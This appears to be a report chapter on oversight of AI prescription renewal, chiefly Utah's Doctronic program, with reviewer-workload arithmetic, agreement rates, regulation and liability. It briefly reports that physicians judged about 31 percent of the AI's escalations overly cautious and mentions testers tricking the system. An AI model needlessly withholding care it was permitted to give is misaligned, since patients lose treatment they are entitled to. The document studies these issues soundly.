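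Suppose a physician has two hours a day to review 240 drafted orders, or 30 seconds each. Of these, 200 are routine renewals that contain one error, and the other 40 contain four. If a 30-second review catches 30 percent of errors, the physician catches an average of 1.5 of the five errors each day. If the renewals skip review, the physician can spend three minutes on each of the other 40 orders. If that longer review catches 70 percent of errors, the physician catches an average of 2.8 each day, even though no one checks the renewals.

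This works only if the software sorts the orders well. If three of the five errors were among the renewals, the physician would catch 1.4 a day, slightly fewer than by rushing through all the orders.

Software can also protect the time physicians have for each review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which isn't specific to medicine, proposes a maximum workload for each reviewer at each level of risk. When the queue exceeds that limit, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. In a hospital, this would make some patients wait longer for a prescription, but managers are more likely to notice a growing queue than reviews that have shrunk to a few seconds each.

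Renewal orders that skip review still need some checking, because the software can sort them only by what is in the record. A clinician should take a random sample of these orders each month and phone the patients to ask what else they are taking.

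## Prescribing without a physician: the Utah program, the law and liability

Utah has a program that is meant to eventually let AI renew prescriptions on its own. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic's AI would renew medicines for people with chronic conditions. Physicians were still approving every order about seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, although early headlines had described the program as prescribing without doctors.

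### How a renewal proceeds

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists the steps. Patients prove their identity through an outside company and upload a photo of the pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software reads the label, then searches Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, for more recent records. If it finds a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.

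The chatbot then asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about other medicines and supplements, allergies, new illnesses, and whether the patient has had any blood tests that were due. If the AI judges that a renewal fits clinical guidelines, the order goes to the pharmacy with a label showing that an AI produced it. The AI can renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start one or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician.

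The AI must escalate a case that is too complex, contains conflicting information, or suggests the medicine may be causing harm. The agreement doesn't define "too complex". Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists the exclusions as controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion seems to conflict with the list of 192 permitted drugs, which includes metformin, a drug that requires regular kidney tests. All four medicines that the woman with the sore knee takes are on the list, and so is naproxen. The list also includes ketorolac, an NSAID whose tablets carry a five-day limit, although the entry may refer to the eye drops. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital,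 a sedative in some headache pills.

The agreement reduces physician review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

The AI becomes autonomous in phase 2, and the state later tightened the rule for reaching that phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is an improvement, since good results with cholesterol drugs are little evidence of how the AI will perform with anticoagulants. But even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent.

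### What the agreement rates measure

Doctronic's best-known figure, that its treatment plans matched those of physicians in 99.2 percent of cases, comes from a study of 500 urgent care visits by video or phone. Both of the company's founders were among the study's authors. Urgent care mostly involves new and short-lived problems, so the study didn't test the decision a clinician has to make at renewal, which is whether a long-term medicine still suits someone whose health may have changed.

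The standard for a match also seems to have been loose. The AI and the clinician agreed on the main diagnosis in only 81 percent of visits. They disagreed in about 95 visits, but their plans failed to match in only four. So in at least 91 visits, the plans counted as matching even though the diagnoses differed. That can be reasonable, because many minor infections need the same rest and fluids, but it makes the 99.2 percent match rate for plans a weak measure of the AI's judgment.

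The state's data on actual renewals are more relevant. Fierce Healthcare reports that over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the rest. The reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. A second physician reviewed those cases, and at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of all the recommended renewals.

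At these rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests and escalate the other 280. One physician would question about 65 of the recommended renewals, and two physicians about 22. Physicians would consider about 87 of the escalations, or 31 percent, overly cautious.

The 97 percent figure likely overstates how well the AI performed. The second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed whatever it missed. The American College of Physicians (2026) argued to Utah's medical board in June that agreement rates alone don't establish that a tool is safe to use independently.

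In October 2026 Utah authorized Nolla Health's AI to prescribe creams and gels for acne, under an agreement with a firmer standard than Doctronic's. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that two physicians must first review every prescription. To advance, the company needs at least 95 percent agreement and no missed case in which the patient should not have had the drug. The Doctronic agreement lists the rates the company will measure but sets no thresholds for them. Doctronic would miss Nolla's 95 percent threshold if only the first physician's opinion counted (91 percent), but would meet it if a second physician could overrule the first's objection to a renewal (97 percent).

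### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the program only after it was running. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed a letter on April 20 recommending that the state suspend the program immediately. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that people who keep refilling a medicine without reassessment can stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

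The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, that the AI must escalate complex cases, and that a physician was reviewing every renewal. The physician's review is a good reason not to suspend phase 1, but it doesn't answer the board's main worry, which was about renewals that no physician reviews.

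Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle defended the program to Fierce Healthcare, saying that the list of medicines was "very conservative" and that the system checks for drug interactions at every renewal. His co-founder Adam Oskowitz, a physician, has called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor" (Becker's Hospital Review, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*), but no published result supports such a claim.

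About three months into the program, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Because physicians were approving every order, the lack of reported serious incidents is much weaker evidence about the safety of the AI alone than about the AI and its reviewers together.

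Relations have since improved. The board now has a working group that meets with the AI office, and the state has begun an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data. In October, Utah expanded its clinical program, which now includes a refill service from another company, August AI (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Doctronic's agreement ran for 12 months, until October 2026. The state's FAQ leaves any continuation for the AI office to decide and records no decision.

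### Which checks the program can make

Renewing a prescription requires most of the same checks as writing a new one, even though somebody has already chosen the drug and the dose, because the patient's kidney function, illnesses and other medicines may have changed. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who comes in for a renewal and mentions a headache or a rash. The clinician then has to work out whether the medicine is the cause.

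If the woman with the sore knee asked Doctronic to renew her lisinopril, the program would have this to go on:

| Check | What the program can use | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is the prescription current? | Pill bottle, prescription records | A hospital doctor stopped it, but the records still list it as active |
| Interactions | Prescription records, her answers | Ibuprofen that she doesn't think of as a medicine |
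| Kidney function and potassium | Her answer about whether she has had the tests | The results |
| Blood pressure | A home reading, if she has one | Low readings at recent clinic visits |
| New illnesses | Her answers | A diagnosis she has forgotten or didn't understand |
| Side effects | Her answers | Dizziness that she puts down to age |

The program does well on the checks that depend on conversation, and these may be the ones a busy physician does worst. The state's memo notes that clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little review of recent tests or changes in the patient's health.

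The program does worst when it needs information that is in the patient's health record but that the patient can't report. The memo acknowledges this, and that such information matters most in long-term illness. It discusses requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's record or else provide a free telehealth visit, but rejects this as a barrier to care, citing an estimate that 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book the free visit, and ask those who decline why.

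The memo's main argument for the weaker rule is that the state has already excluded the drugs for which a record would matter most. This is unconvincing because metformin, lisinopril and furosemide are all still on the list. The memo's proposal to set requirements drug by drug is better. For apixaban, the AI would ask about bleeding, recent use of NSAIDs or aspirin, and upcoming surgery before each refill, and refer any "yes" to a physician. The patient would also need current laboratory results on file and a physician visit at about 90 days. Chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would require a recent blood test. The same reasoning applies to furosemide, also a diuretic, and to lisinopril, but the memo proposes nothing for either. Requiring a recent kidney test for each drug that calls for one would protect the patients who take these drugs without excluding everyone who lacks a regular doctor.

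### A wrong renewal or a lapsed prescription

Refusing or delaying a renewal can also hurt people. The memo cites estimates that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. A renewal service could prevent far fewer deaths than that, because the estimate includes people who forget their tablets or decide to stop. Pavelle attributes about 30 percent of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, but his examples of friction include being unable to afford the medicine, which easier renewals don't fix.

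The balance also differs by drug. If the woman's apixaban ran out, she could have a stroke. If her naproxen ran out (supposing someone had prescribed it), her knee would hurt, but renewing it wrongly could cause a serious bleed. When the facts are uncertain, the safer default is therefore to withhold naproxen but keep her on apixaban while a physician promptly reviews her case.

Suppose that a share u of renewal requests are for a medicine that no longer suits the patient, and that sending a request to a physician causes a lapse in a share d of cases. Suppose also that the physician catches every unsuitable request, which is flattering to physicians. Automatic renewal then does less harm overall only if:

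u × harm of a wrong renewal < (1 − u) × d × harm of a lapse

If 2 percent of requests are unsuitable and 20 percent of patients run out of medication while waiting for physician review, automatic renewal is better unless a wrong renewal is more than 9.8 times as harmful as a lapse. If review is fast enough that only 2 percent run out, that threshold falls to about 1. The case for leaving out the physician therefore depends heavily on how long review takes. Doctronic already offers video visits with its own doctors for $39, so it could presumably review most renewals within a day.

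Utah law also lets a pharmacist who has the prescription on file dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine without the prescriber's authorization, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The memo cites this as a precedent for renewing medicines on limited information. It is a fair precedent, but it also weakens the argument from urgency, because some patients running out of medicine can already get an emergency refill while they wait for a physician.

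### State licensing law

According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. Utah hasn't changed its licensing law for Doctronic. Instead, a 2024 statute lets the state's AI office and the agency that regulates a profession suspend enforcement of particular rules for one company at a time. The Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement. Either side can end the agreement at any time, and it doesn't apply in other states.

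The agreement also protects doctors. The division will not discipline a physician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient. The state tells patients in its FAQ that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched". The written standards may be unchanged, but the division has agreed not to enforce some of them against the named prescriber.

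Utah can suspend enforcement only temporarily, so it is considering what might replace the suspension. One option in the slides of State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* is to license an AI somewhat as states license physicians, with an FDA evaluation in place of medical school and then a monitored "digital residency". Another option is for AI to work permanently under a physician's supervision.

### The FDA's test

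States license the people who practice medicine, while the FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 federal law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some clinical decision support software from device regulation. To qualify, the software must make its recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them and so need not rely primarily on the software. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on how it applies this test. It is now more lenient toward software that offers a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate.

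The test depends on what a clinician is able to review, so a decision support program that clearly lays out its reasons can pass even if hurried doctors approve everything it suggests without reading the reasons.

Doctronic's system seems to fall outside the exemption. Its chatbot deals directly with patients, and from phase 2 no clinician would see a recommendation before it took effect. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that supports the medical board, cites several legal scholars who argue that autonomous prescribing systems are probably medical devices. Doctronic's executives regard the service as the practice of medicine, which would leave its regulation to the states. They wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

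The FDA has not intervened so far. In January it declined to comment, saying the matter was outside its purview, and by July it had signaled that it didn't plan to act, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). This is an enforcement choice that a later administration could reverse. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the agency, compares it with medical marijuana, where the FDA has deferred to the states without any change in federal law.

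### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, most software that informs treatment decisions will count as a high-risk AI system. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

The EU AI Act makes the degree of human oversight depend on the risk, the context and how autonomous the system is, and it doesn't require a person to approve each decision. Article 14 does require two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. A prescribing system with a physician on the loop could therefore comply, although national laws on who may prescribe would still apply.

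These duties aren't yet in force for medical devices. They were originally due to start on August 2, 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to August 2, 2028.

### The bill to let AI prescribe

US federal law allows pharmacies to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to administer them. In January 2025, Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the Healthy Technology Act, which would let an AI system count as such a practitioner if a state statute authorized it to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized the system.

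The bill would require authorization from both the state and the FDA. Doctronic operates under a temporary agreement and has announced no FDA authorization, so it would probably not qualify. Requiring both would also settle the current dispute over whether the state or the FDA regulates such systems. The bill went to a House committee and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

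### Who is liable

When a physician approves an AI's recommendation and it harms the patient, the patient can sue the physician for malpractice. The usual question is whether a reasonably careful physician would have approved it, and the software's recommendation is unlikely to be a complete defense. The patient may also sue the developer, but it is difficult and expensive to prove that a defect in the software caused a particular answer.

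A physician who overrides the AI takes a different risk. If the AI was right, the audit log will contain the correct advice and the physician's decision to reject it, and the patient's lawyer can show both to a jury. A physician who wrongly follows the AI can at least cite its advice in their defence. This may lead physicians to accept advice they doubt, though juries could also come to blame those who follow software blindly.

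In Utah's program, the responsible physician may never have seen the case. According to the state's FAQ, every prescription goes out under the name and license of a physician, who approves it either directly or through a protocol written for the AI. Once only a sample of prescriptions is reviewed, most approvals will come through the protocol. The licensing division has agreed not to discipline physicians for approving prescriptions this way, but patients can still sue, so a physician could face a lawsuit over a renewal that he or she had no opportunity to stop.

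Doctronic's terms of service initially said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, according to the state's memo. At $4 a renewal, a patient who renewed four medicines every 90 days would pay about $32 in six months, so the cap would have been $200, even for a stroke. The office told the company to remove the malpractice waiver and not to apply the cap to renewals. According to the FAQ, companies in the program may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and they must either insure themselves against the AI's mistakes or show that they can pay.

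The objection that putting a physician in the loop shifts blame from developers to doctors is strong here. Public Citizen warns that clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. Utah's insurance rule partly addresses this, because the insurance should compensate a patient without ruining the doctor. But the doctor's name is still on the prescription, and US insurers must report malpractice payments made on a physician's behalf to a national database that hospitals check before granting privileges.

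It would be fairer to assign liability to whoever could have prevented the error. A physician who had the kidney result on the screen and time to read it should be liable for ignoring it. If the software never prompted for the result, or hid it, the company should be liable. If no physician looked at the renewal, the company made the decision and should clearly be responsible. Naming a prescriber obscures who is responsible, but Utah can't easily drop the name because federal law still requires a licensed practitioner behind every prescription.
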